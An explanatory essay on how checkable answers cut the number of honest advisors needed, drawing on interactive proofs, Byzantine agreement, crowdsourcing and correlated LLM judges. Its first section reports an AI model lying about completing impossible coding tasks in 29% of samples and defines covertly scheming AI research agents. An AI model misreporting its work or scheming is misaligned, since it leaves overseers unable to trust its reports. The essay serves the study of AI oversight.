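# How checking advice reduces the number of honest advisors needed

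## What counts as an honest advisor, and what counts as checking?

A person or machine that cannot work out an answer alone can ask others, but some of them may lie. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s, first as a question about what a mathematical proof is and later as a practical concern for anyone who runs heavy computations on someone else's servers. AI safety researchers have taken it up because they expect to depend on AI systems for answers they cannot produce themselves, including whether other AI systems are safe. The number of honest advisors needed varies a great deal from one question to the next, and it seems to vary with how well the asker can check the advice.

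An asker wants the answer to a question, and n advisors have the answer or claim to. Of these, h are honest, and the fraction h/n is the honest share. The asker does not know which advisors are honest and usually has only an assumption about h, such as "at least one of these two". The technical literature calls the asker a verifier, client, learner or referee, and the advisor a prover, server or worker. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses neural networks in both roles. Its definition specifies that the verifier cannot solve the problem without help, that any one of the provers could solve it if the decision were its own, and that the two sides' objectives are not quite the same.

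### Honest and dishonest advisors

"Honest" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, study an asker who must pick the better of two machine-learning models with the help of two rival advisors, called provers. They call a prover honest if it runs the algorithm that the protocol prescribes, whatever its intentions, and malicious if it is free to deviate. This definition is enough in a mathematical setting, where the prescribed algorithm computes the right answer. Most questions have no such algorithm. For those, an honest advisor must follow the agreed procedure and report what it believes to be true, though it may still be mistaken.

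A dishonest advisor may say anything. It can tell the truth for months to build trust before telling one lie, refuse to answer, or agree on a story with the other dishonest advisors beforehand. Theorists allow all of this because a guarantee that holds against every strategy doesn't depend on guesses about what the liars want. Some procedures do forbid the advisors to communicate once the questioning starts.

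Incentives can also make advisors honest, at least in part. Canetti and colleagues observe that protocols like theirs often "seem to" keep their guarantees when both advisors are selfish and want opposite outcomes, and they mention a related protocol in commercial use that pays competing advisors for being truthful. Their theorems assume an honest advisor, so they apply to selfish advisors only if the incentives make one of them honest.

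Mistakes are harder to distinguish from lies when the advisors are AIs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, discusses AI agents that do research on AI safety. It defines an agent as "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and deliberately excludes isolated misbehaviour. The paper also cites OpenAI's finding that its model GPT-5.5, given impossible coding tasks, lied about having completed them in 29% of samples. A model can lie in this way without scheming, but it is still a dishonest advisor on that question, so ruling out scheming does not establish that h is greater than zero.

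Advisors are also hard to count. Ten copies of one model give ten answers, but they share weights and training data, so they are likely to share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is safe. If the papers are treated as independent, together they make the risk look low. But if all ten rest on the same unexamined assumption about how such models work, the risk is much higher than it looks, even though nobody has lied. To count its advisors, an asker must therefore work out how many different ways they could be wrong.

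### A question with a cheap check

A check is a test that the asker can run on an answer with much less work than producing the answer would take. Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, surveys how a weak computer can hand work to a powerful one that it does not trust. She requires that verifying a result take significantly less time than computing it, since otherwise the weak computer might as well do the job itself. She also wants proving the result to add only moderate extra work, because even a powerful server can't produce a proof that takes exponentially longer than the computation.

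In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, the mathematician Carl Pomerance (1996) recalls a high-school contest around 1960 in which he had five minutes to factor 8051. He was sure he could try every possible divisor up to the square root, about 90, in that time. But he suspected a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

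Suppose instead that an advisor tells the asker "83". The asker divides 8051 by 83 and gets exactly 97, which confirms the answer. The asker doesn't need to know the trick or have any opinion of the advisor. This saves only a modest amount of work for a number this small, since someone trying the primes in order would reach 83 at the twenty-third division. The asker must request a factor other than 1 and 8051, because otherwise an advisor could pass the test with a useless answer.

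For larger numbers, finding a factor takes vastly more work than checking one. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X and claimed that it divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a list of factoring challenges that a security company began in 1991. He said only that he had used "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* called that account dubious and guessed that he had tested primes at random, but it treated the result as certain because anyone could do the division. The real method came out a few days later. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), Lu had run a known algorithm on graphics processors for about 4,900 processor-days, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Factoring RSA-250, a slightly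 smaller number, took roughly 2,700 core-years (2,700 years of work for one processor core), according to the announcement from LORIA, a French computer science laboratory. Checking a factor takes one division. Cook's *New RSA number factored* prints RSA-260 with both its factors, which a reader can multiply on a home computer in an instant.

An easy check is useless if the advisor supplies nothing to check. In late November 2026 Elon Musk wrote that he had heard from several people that an AI laboratory might have broken RSA-2048, a form of the encryption that protects much of the internet. Business Standard's *Explained* pointed out that no laboratory had demonstrated this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traced part of the alarm to an app developer's post about rumours, to which Musk was replying, and reported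 that the research paper at the centre of the excitement did not concern RSA. One factor of a 2,048-bit challenge number would have persuaded sceptics, because anyone could check it in a second. Musk offered only the word of several people, who may all have heard the rumour from the same place.

An asker can't assume that advice will be easy to check. Kalai notes that we still don't know whether verifying a proof is in general easier than finding one, which is the P versus NP problem. Even if it is easier, as people usually guess, she adds that experts believe long computations in general have no written proof that a reader could verify much faster than by redoing the work. Some checks also require laboratory work. Canetti and colleagues give the example of models that predict how proteins interact. To test a single prediction, a laboratory may have to synthesise the proteins, purify them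 and image them under an electron microscope. Such tests are trustworthy, but an asker can run very few of them.

### A question without one

The second example is the question "Is this AI system safe to deploy?" The asker might be a company's leadership or a regulator, and the advisors might be human experts, AI systems or both. The advisors deliver an overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues define as an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming.

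Nothing here corresponds to dividing by 83. The direct test would be to deploy the system where it could do serious harm and see whether it does, but that risks causing the very harm in question. Researchers instead run honesty evaluations, train small models with known defects to study, or look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much can be inferred from these results about the system in question. An advisor who thinks the system is unsafe may be able to produce a transcript of it misbehaving, which can be fairly decisive, but an advisor who thinks it is safe has no comparable evidence. Even hindsight is a weak test of a risk estimate, because a 2% risk of disaster is consistent with either outcome.

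Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, but an asker can still check the answers to some fuzzy tasks. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet anyone can look and reliably say whether there is a bus in it, and that is a good check for the asker. Checking is harder for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues put much of safety assessment in this group. The asker can still look at the answer to such a task, but looking does not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to serve as a check.

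A test's error rates measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The more dangerous error is accepting a wrong answer, and the test's false-acceptance rate is the probability of this error. The rate is zero when we check a proposed factor of 8051 by division, barring arithmetic mistakes. It is higher when an expert checks a two-hundred-page safety report by reading it, but nobody knows how much higher.

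### Soundness and completeness

An asker wants any procedure for taking advice to be sound and complete. Soundness guarantees that the asker won't accept a false answer, and completeness guarantees that it will accept the true one when an honest advisor offers it.

Hammond and Adam-Day state the standard definition for one verifier and one prover. Let X be a set of problems and S the subset for which the right verdict is "accept". In their running example X consists of computer programs paired with specifications, and S contains the pairs in which the program does what the specification demands. The verifier and the prover exchange messages about some x in X until the verifier accepts or rejects. Their procedure is valid, with error rates ε_c and ε_s, if two conditions hold:

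- Completeness: if x is in S, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c when it deals with the prescribed, honest prover.
- Soundness: if x is not in S, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever prover it deals with.

The definition also requires that ε_c + ε_s be less than 1, which rules out guessing. A verifier who ignores the prover and accepts every claim with probability p has ε_c = 1 − p and ε_s = p, which add up to exactly 1. The condition also rules out a regulator who forbids every deployment, since that regulator never accepts a false "safe" (ε_s = 0) but never accepts a true one either (ε_c = 1).

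Completeness is a guarantee about one particular prover, while soundness covers all provers, so the two can need different numbers of honest advisors. If every advisor in the 8051 example is dishonest, they may offer 67, 71 or 89, and the asker rejects each number by dividing. They may also all claim that 8051 is prime. No single division can confirm that, and an asker who accepts only a working factor won't accept it. The asker ends up with no answer, but hasn't accepted a false one. Soundness therefore needs no honest advisors here, while completeness needs one to supply a factor such as 83.

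In other procedures, soundness itself depends on an honest advisor. In refereed delegation, as *Specular* (2022) describes it, a client gives the same computation to two servers and assumes that at least one is honest. If their results agree, the client accepts, so two dishonest servers that return the same false result would deceive it. If the results differ, the client searches for the step where the computations diverge and redoes that step itself. Canetti and colleagues' definition also relies on an honest advisor. It requires that the asker end up, with high probability, with a model nearly as good as the better of the two offered, provided that one advisor is honest, no matter which one it is or what the other does. If both lie, the definition guarantees nothing. Where the asker can only compare opinions, soundness requires at least an honest majority.

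Computational soundness is a weaker guarantee. Kalai uses the term for procedures that an advisor could cheat in principle, but only with more computing power than any advisor realistically has. Such guarantees typically rest on an unproved assumption, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. They don't protect the asker from an advisor who has found a way around the assumption, which matters more when the advisors are much cleverer than the asker.

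The claim to examine is that, for a given number of advisors, the smallest h that gives an asker both guarantees falls as checking gets easier and more reliable. It falls from a majority or more, when the asker can only compare opinions, to a single honest advisor, when a quick test settles the question. Ease and reliability are separate properties. A tired reviewer's glance at a safety report is easy but unreliable, while the protein experiment is reliable but takes a lot of work. The claim would be false if some question had an easy, reliable check and still required most of the advisors to be honest. It would also be in doubt if a lone honest advisor could regularly prevail on questions the asker cannot check.

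## Why does advice that cannot be checked need an honest majority or more?

An asker who cannot check any answers can still see which advisors agree. But dishonest advisors choose whom to agree with, and once they make up half the panel, they can make the pattern of agreement useless.

Suppose ten critics rate six films, A to F, for someone who will never see any of them. Five critics are honest, and they rate A, B and C highest. The other five have agreed to swap A with F, B with E and C with D, so they give each film the rating an honest critic would give its counterpart. They also copy the small disagreements that honest critics have. The two sets of ratings are equally consistent, so the asker cannot tell which set is honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes this attack on a manager who pays many strangers to rate items. The paper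 states it for an honest share below one half, but it also works at exactly one half.

No way of processing the ratings avoids this problem. The asker sees the same ratings whether A is the best film and the critics who prefer A are honest, or F is the best film and the critics who prefer F are honest. Any rule the asker follows, even a randomized one, therefore names A with the same probability q in both cases. The rule is right with probability q in the first case and at most 1 − q in the second. At least one of these probabilities is no more than 1/2, so no rule can guarantee more than a 1/2 chance of being right. If only a quarter of the critics are honest, the liars can form three decoy groups, each with its own permutation of the titles, and the best possible guarantee falls to 1/4.

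An asker with a prior opinion doesn't do much better. If it thought A was 70% likely to be better than F, and has no reason to trust one group over the other, its estimate is still 70% after hearing from both. The attack requires the liars to know roughly what the honest advisors will say, but a liar who knows the true answer can usually work that out.

The same trick fails on the factoring problem, where one division exposes a false factor. The films have no equivalent test, so the asker would have to watch some of them. Steinhardt and colleagues show that a limited number of the manager's own ratings can be enough even when most raters are dishonest.

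If more than half the advisors are honest and honest advisors never make mistakes, the liars are outnumbered and the asker can follow the majority. One half is therefore the exact limit in this ideal case.

### Chips that test each other

The asker can't get around this limit by having the advisors check each other, as a well-known puzzle shows. In the puzzle, you have a box of computer chips, and any chip can test any other. A good chip always correctly reports whether the chip it tests is good or faulty, but a faulty chip may report anything. The task is to find the faulty chips from the reports alone.

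*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) shows that when a computer's units test one another, the good units must be a majority for the tests to always identify every faulty unit. If up to t of the n units may be faulty, such a set of tests exists if and only if n is at least 2t + 1.

The mirror attack also works with four chips, two of them faulty. The good chips, A and B, pass each other and fail C and D. The faulty chips, C and D, can pass each other and fail A and B. The reports could be the same if C and D were the good ones.

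If we add a fifth chip, E, which is good, and every chip tests every other, then A, B and E all pass each other. Every test in the loop from A to B to E and back to A is therefore a pass. The chips in such a loop are either all good or all faulty, because a good chip reports correctly, so the next chip it passes is also good, and so on round the loop. At most two chips are faulty, so these three must be good, and we can use their reports to find out whether C and D are good.

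The arrangement of the tests matters as well as the majority. Preparata and colleagues prove that at least t other units must test each unit, since otherwise all of its testers might be faulty. Five chips in a ring, each testing the next, can find a single faulty chip but not always two. Suppose chip 1 is faulty and passes chip 2, chip 5 fails chip 1, and all the other reports are passes. The reports would be the same if chip 2 were also faulty and passed chip 3, so they don't show whether chip 2 is faulty. They still identify chip 1 as faulty, so someone who can replace it and test again makes progress.

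Every good chip in this puzzle reports correctly on the chips it checks, but the person testing them still needs a majority to be good, because that person can't tell which reports to trust. If one chip were known to be good, a majority would no longer be necessary, since that chip's reports would show which of the others are good. A regulator that has AI systems audit one another is in a similar position, unless it can establish by some other means that a particular auditor is sound.

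### When honest advisors make mistakes

Unlike good chips, honest advisors sometimes err, so the honest share needed rises above one half. Suppose a large panel votes on a yes/no question, and a share s of its advisors is honest. Each honest advisor is right with probability p, independently of the others, and every dishonest advisor votes for the wrong answer. The fraction of correct votes will be close to s × p. The majority is right if this fraction exceeds one half, so s must be greater than 1/(2p).

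| Accuracy of an honest advisor (p) | Honest share needed, 1/(2p) |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 50% |
| 90% | more than 55.6% |
| 80% | more than 62.5% |
| 60% | more than 83.3% |

If 60 of 100 advisors are honest and right 80% of the time, and the other 40 all vote for the wrong answer, the panel can expect 48 correct votes and 52 wrong ones. The correct answer still gets a majority about one time in five, by luck. With 1,000 advisors in the same proportions, it does so less than one time in fifty, so enlarging the panel makes the result worse. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, as stated in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and approaches certainty, if voters are independent and each is better than chance. Here the reverse happens because the average voter is right only 48% of the time, so a wrong majority becomes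 almost certain as the panel grows.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which the liars know the right answer and always vote against it. If the liars are as fallible as the honest advisors and each votes against their own private belief, they will sometimes be right by accident, and the threshold falls back to one half. But if forty liars, each independently right 80% of the time, first vote in private, they will almost always find the right answer and can then all vote against it. So the extra honest advisors are needed against liars who coordinate or who know more than the honest advisors do.

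### Comparing answers over many questions

Someone who asks many questions can do better than take a separate vote on each one, because the answers show how often each advisor agrees with the others. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, a 2014 paper on paid online workers, explains why this record is informative even when nobody knows the right answers. Two workers who never make mistakes never disagree, while a worker who guesses at random disagrees with a good worker about half the time. Frequent disagreement with the others therefore suggests that a worker makes many mistakes.

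If two advisors err independently with probabilities e₁ and e₂, they agree on a yes/no question with probability 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂, the chance that both are right or both are wrong. Three advisors form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown error rates. Suppose Ann and Bob agree on 74% of questions, Ann and Cal on 66%, and Bob and Cal on 62%. Error rates of 10% for Ann, 20% for Bob and 30% for Cal fit these numbers, but error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% fit them too, because reversing every answer leaves the agreement unchanged. The asker can choose between the two solutions only by assuming that the advisors are better than chance.

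Once the asker knows the error rates, it can weight the votes. The best weight for an independent advisor with error rate e is the logarithm of (1 − e)/e, which gives Ann about 2.6 times Cal's weight. An advisor who errs half the time gets no weight. One who is nearly always wrong gets a negative weight, so the asker can learn from a consistent liar by treating its answers as evidence for the opposite.

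Sensible liars will therefore not lie consistently. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, assume that liars can choose which questions to lie about and collude perfectly. Their method still recovers every advisor's error rate, given enough questions, if at least n/2 + 2 of the n advisors are honest. Their definition of honesty is fairly demanding, because honest advisors must err independently, each at a rate that is below one half and the same for every question. A panel of 100 needs 52 such advisors, whereas a simple vote on a single question would need 63 at p = 0.8 and 84 at p = 0.6.

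They also show why the method can't go much lower. With exactly half the advisors honest, they construct a case in which two different sets of error rates fit the same agreement record. As in the example of the two groups of film critics, one set makes the first half of the panel reliable and the other makes the second half reliable.

The improvement takes a lot of data. In Kleindessner and Awasthi's bound, the error in the estimated error rates shrinks only as the fourth root of the error in the measured agreement rates. Halving the error in the estimates could therefore take 256 times as many questions, although the method may do better in practice. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*, another 2018 paper, simulated 100 workers and 1,000 yes/no tasks. As the share of adversaries rose from zero to 50%, majority voting became steadily less accurate. The Dawid–Skene method, a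 standard way of estimating error rates and answers together, stayed accurate almost up to 50% when each worker labelled 100 tasks, but fell nearly to chance when each labelled only two or ten. A method that sorts workers into clusters stayed accurate even with that few labels.

A good record also gives weak protection on any single question. Liars who answer 999 questions honestly and then coordinate a lie on the last one will have very low estimated error rates. This matters little to someone labelling thousands of photographs, where one bad label does no harm, but it matters a great deal if the last question is whether to deploy an AI system.

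### Three generals

So far a single asker has heard every advisor directly. If several people have to act on the same advice, a dishonest advisor can tell them different things, and they may also lie to each other about what they heard. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe this as a problem for an army camped around an enemy city. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. Two conditions must hold:

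- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

If one of three generals is a traitor and they exchange only oral messages, no procedure can guarantee both conditions, even though a majority of the generals are loyal. Call the generals the commander and his two lieutenants, Lea and Max. Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Max is a traitor and tells Lea, "He said retreat." Lea has to attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose that the commander is the traitor. He tells Lea to attack and Max to retreat, and Max truthfully tells Lea, "He said retreat." Lea has heard the same words as before, so she attacks again. By the same reasoning, Max, who heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lea, has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things,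 which breaks the first condition. More rounds of talk don't help if the traitor keeps to his story.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of such informal reasoning, because they say it has produced equally plausible proofs of false results. They cite a rigorous proof and then extend the result to larger armies. Suppose some procedure allowed 3m generals to cope with m traitors. Three generals could then follow it, with each playing the parts of m generals. A single traitor among the three would control only m parts, which the procedure can tolerate, so three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with m traitors therefore takes at least 3m + 1 generals, which means that more than two thirds must be loyal.

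Four generals can cope with one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each of them tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three reports he then has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, a loyal lieutenant has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports. They therefore make the same decision, whatever he told them. (If there is no majority, they retreat.)

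With signatures, the generals no longer need a loyal majority. Suppose that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection, and that anyone can verify a signature. A disloyal Max can no longer invent a "retreat" order from a loyal commander, because he can't forge the commander's signature. If the commander is the traitor and signs two different orders, Lea and Max show them to each other. Both then know that he is a traitor, and they reach the same decision by applying the same fixed rule to the same pair of orders. Lamport and colleagues extend this to any number of traitors by having each lieutenant add a signature to every new order and pass it on. The method needs only two loyal generals, since agreement takes at least two.

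This solution assumes a synchronous network, in which messages arrive within a known time. A lieutenant must be able to detect a missing message, for example by waiting for a fixed period, to know when he has seen every order. If messages could take arbitrarily long, he couldn't tell a traitor's silence from a slow messenger, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The signatures let the generals check who said what, but not whether attacking is a good idea. A traitor can still sign bad advice. Lamport and colleagues make the same point about computers that read from a faulty sensor, such as a radar. Their procedure can ensure that all the computers use the same reading, but not that the reading is correct. To choose a sensible plan, the generals still have to combine their opinions by something like a majority vote, so the limits on voting still apply. Checking signatures reduces the number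 of loyal generals needed for agreement from more than two thirds of the generals to two, but it doesn't reduce the number needed for good advice.

### Advisors who make the same mistakes

The 1/(2p) threshold assumes that honest advisors err independently. If they all learned from the same flawed textbook, they will make the same mistakes, and adding more of them won't help. In the extreme case, where honest advisors are each right 80% of the time (p = 0.8) and always give the same answer, a panel made up entirely of honest advisors is still wrong 20% of the time.

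A formula from survey statistics measures the loss. Average the estimates of n equally good advisors, each with error variance v. If their errors are independent, the average has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The number of independent advisors who would do equally well is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten advisors with r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent advisors. A hundred count as 1.98, and adding more can never bring the effective size above 1/r, which here is two. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the general point that dependent sources count as fewer independent ones.

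Kohli measured this correlation for language models, which developers often use in panels to judge the work of other models. Nine models from seven developers were given 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges like them could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The panel as a whole answered 72.0% of the items correctly, and its best member answered 71.8% correctly.

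Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped either. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when Kohli used the right answers to set the weights.

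Other panels have given similar numbers. *SynthAVE*, a 2026 paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 judge configurations and found an average error correlation of 0.36, which is equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving an existing judge a new prompt. The panel still beat each of its members, so a small effective size doesn't make a panel useless. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges supplied only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes when their answers were scored as right or wrong. The same judges were worth 2.3 to 3.75 independent human labels when the task was to match the spread of human opinion, so effective size depends on what one is measuring.

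Choosing judges for diversity as well as accuracy helps a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with lower-ranked judges. The strong judges they removed had mostly duplicated each other's judgments. The swaps raised one measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

More accurate models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. These are rates of agreement, so they can't be used as r in the formula. More accurate models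 made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A panel of only the best available models may therefore give less variety than one that includes some weaker models.

These measurements all concern mistakes, but dishonesty can be correlated too. Human experts each have their own motives, so six out of ten may be honest. Ten copies of one AI model either all have a hidden objective or all lack it, so the number of honest copies is more likely to be ten or zero than six. A majority vote among them gives the asker almost no protection.

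## Why is one honest advisor enough when an answer carries its own proof?

Ten dishonest copies of one model do much less harm on a question like factoring 8051, because the asker can test each advisor's answer in turn and accept the first one that passes. Some answers, such as a factor, can be tested directly, while others need a certificate, which is extra information that lets the asker check the answer without further help.

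Suppose a true answer with its certificate always passes the test, and a false answer passes with probability at most δ, whatever certificate comes with it. If all n advisors lie, the chance that any of their answers passes is at most nδ. As in the 8051 example, soundness therefore needs no honest advisors, while completeness needs one who knows the answer and can produce the certificate. The other advisors can't outvote that one or help a false answer pass by agreeing on it, because the test doesn't depend on how many advisors give an answer.

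Dishonest advisors can still waste the asker's time. If checking an answer takes 1% of the work of producing it, and the only honest advisor is the last of a hundred, checking all hundred answers takes as much work as producing the answer alone.

### Checking a matrix product

Matrices are tables of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly, for instance when they run neural networks. The ordinary way of multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, A and B, takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the million entries in the product, or a billion in all. Suppose an advisor has done this and claims that the product is C. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test such a claim:

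1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to get a column r of random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two final columns are identical, and reject it otherwise.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. The asker saves work by never computing AB. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only a million multiplications, so one round, which does this three times, takes three million.

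For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the advisor's answer C has 51 as its last entry. If r is (1, 1), the asker gets (41, 93) from A and B but (41, 94) from C, and rejects the answer. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the asker accepts the wrong answer. The test catches this error exactly when the second coin toss gives a 1.

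The same reasoning applies to any false C. The difference D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say d in row i and column j. C passes only if Dr is zero in every row. In row i, Dr equals d times the jth toss plus a sum that depends only on the other tosses. Whatever that sum is, at most one of the two possible results of the jth toss makes the total zero. A false C therefore passes a round with probability at most 1/2, even if only one of its million entries is wrong.

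After 20 independent rounds, the probability that a false matrix passes is at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The asker has done 60 million multiplications, 6% of the billion. If nine of ten advisors lie, the chance that any of their false matrices passes is still below one in 100,000. The asker can do better by drawing the entries of r from the whole numbers 0 to 999,999 instead of from 0 and 1. At most one of these million values can let an error go undetected, so a single round of three million multiplications reduces the chance to one in a million.

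The bound holds against any liar, as long as the advisor gives the asker C before the asker picks r. An advisor who knew that r would be (1, 1) could change the first row of the small product from (19, 22) to (20, 21), which has the same sum, and pass the check every time. The arithmetic must also be exact. If the computer rounds its numbers, the asker has to tolerate small differences and can miss small errors as a result.

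### A search for giant primes

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) has used volunteers' computers since 1996 to look for primes of the form 2^P − 1. The candidates have millions of digits, and testing one can take a computer up to a month. The project depends on strangers, who might lie and whose machines sometimes make errors.

For most of its history, GIMPS dealt with this by having a second computer repeat each test. GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* describes the procedure. Each computer sent in the last 64 bits of its final result, and if the two disagreed, further computers ran the test until two results matched. The repeat took as long as the original and usually came about eight years later, but it was worth doing because about 1.5% of the runs that reported no serious errors were wrong. The software also shifted the starting number by a random amount in each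 run, so that a programming bug would be very unlikely to produce the same wrong result twice. In effect, GIMPS was comparing opinions and trying to keep their errors independent. Two dishonest volunteers given the same candidate could still have agreed on a false result.

In 2020 GIMPS added certificates for a test based on Fermat's discovery that if N is prime and does not divide a, then a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. For N = 15 and a = 2, the remainder of 2¹⁴ is 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. With giant numbers too, the volunteer's computer can determine that a candidate is composite but has no factor to offer as proof.

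It can show that it did the calculation correctly. The calculation is essentially a long chain of squarings, in which the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by N. The volunteer claims that T squarings lead from x to y. The cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak devised a way to check this without repeating the chain. The volunteer also supplies the midpoint z, which splits the claim into two claims of half the length: T/2 squarings lead from x to z, and another T/2 lead from z to y. The asker picks a random number r and merges them into one claim, that T/2 squarings lead from x^r × z to z^r × y. They repeat this until the claim concerns a single squaring, which the asker does itself. Even a chain of 31 million squarings takes only 25 halvings. (In practice a formula computes r from the claim and the midpoint, so the whole proof fits in a file.)

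With N = 101, for example, squaring 3 four times gives 9, 81, 97 and 16. The volunteer claims that the result is 16 and the midpoint is 81. If r is 2, the merged claim starts at 3² × 81, which leaves remainder 22, and ends at 81² × 16, which leaves remainder 37. Squaring 22 twice gives 80 and then 37, so the merged claim holds.

According to GIMPS, such a proof "cannot be faked" and takes less than a hundredth as long as the old double-check. But *Certifying Giant Nonprimes*, a 2023 paper by Hoffmann, Hubáček, Pietrzak and colleagues, reported that the proofs then in use at GIMPS and a similar project, PrimeGrid, caught only benign errors, such as hardware faults, and gave no guarantee against a volunteer who set out to deceive. The paper added that people at both projects knew about this weakness.

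The weakness comes from numbers other than 1 that give 1 when multiplied by themselves a few times. With N = 101, one such number is 100, because 100² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 101. A liar multiplies the true result, 16, by 100 and claims that the answer is 85. It also multiplies the midpoint by 100, which gives 20. If the asker picks r = 1, the merged claim is that squaring 60 twice gives 84. This is true, so later checks find nothing wrong. The lie works for every odd r, so it succeeds half the time. Pietrzak designed his proof for settings in which nobody can find such numbers, but someone searching for primes can't choose candidates to suit the proof.

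GIMPS's claim is about its own proofs, which concern Mersenne numbers, 2^P − 1. Hoffmann and colleagues' general warning covers those proofs and also PrimeGrid's, which concern Proth numbers, k × 2^n + 1. The forgery they work out in detail "certifies" any Proth prime as composite, with a fixed chance of success on each attempt. GIMPS still made its claim on a page last updated in October 2024. Unless the project has changed its proofs since 2023, the claim holds for accidental errors but is too strong for deliberate fraud.

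A false report that a number is composite could hide a prime for years, whereas a false report of a prime does little harm because apparent primes are rare and GIMPS retests each one several times with different software and hardware. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore designed a sound certificate for the claim that a Proth number is composite. In its interactive form, even a liar with unlimited computing power has only a negligible chance of passing a prime off as composite. For the largest Proth prime then known, repeating the test would take about 31 million multiplications, while checking the new certificate takes 10,046, about 4,000 more than the earlier, forgeable version needed. With this modest extra work, PrimeGrid could stop relying on its volunteers' good faith when they report that a Proth number is composite.

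### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a mathematical proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A reader who runs the checker doesn't have to trust the author or follow the argument. In September 2026 OpenAI announced on a press call a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, without publishing the proof. The Next Web pointed out that two mathematicians working on related problems, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had meanwhile published preprints with Lean proofs that anyone could run. At the time, outsiders could check the two mathematicians' results but had to take OpenAI's on trust.

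Writing a proof in Lean takes extra work, though perhaps not a prohibitive amount. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. On those figures, formalising and verifying the solution added about a fifth to the time.

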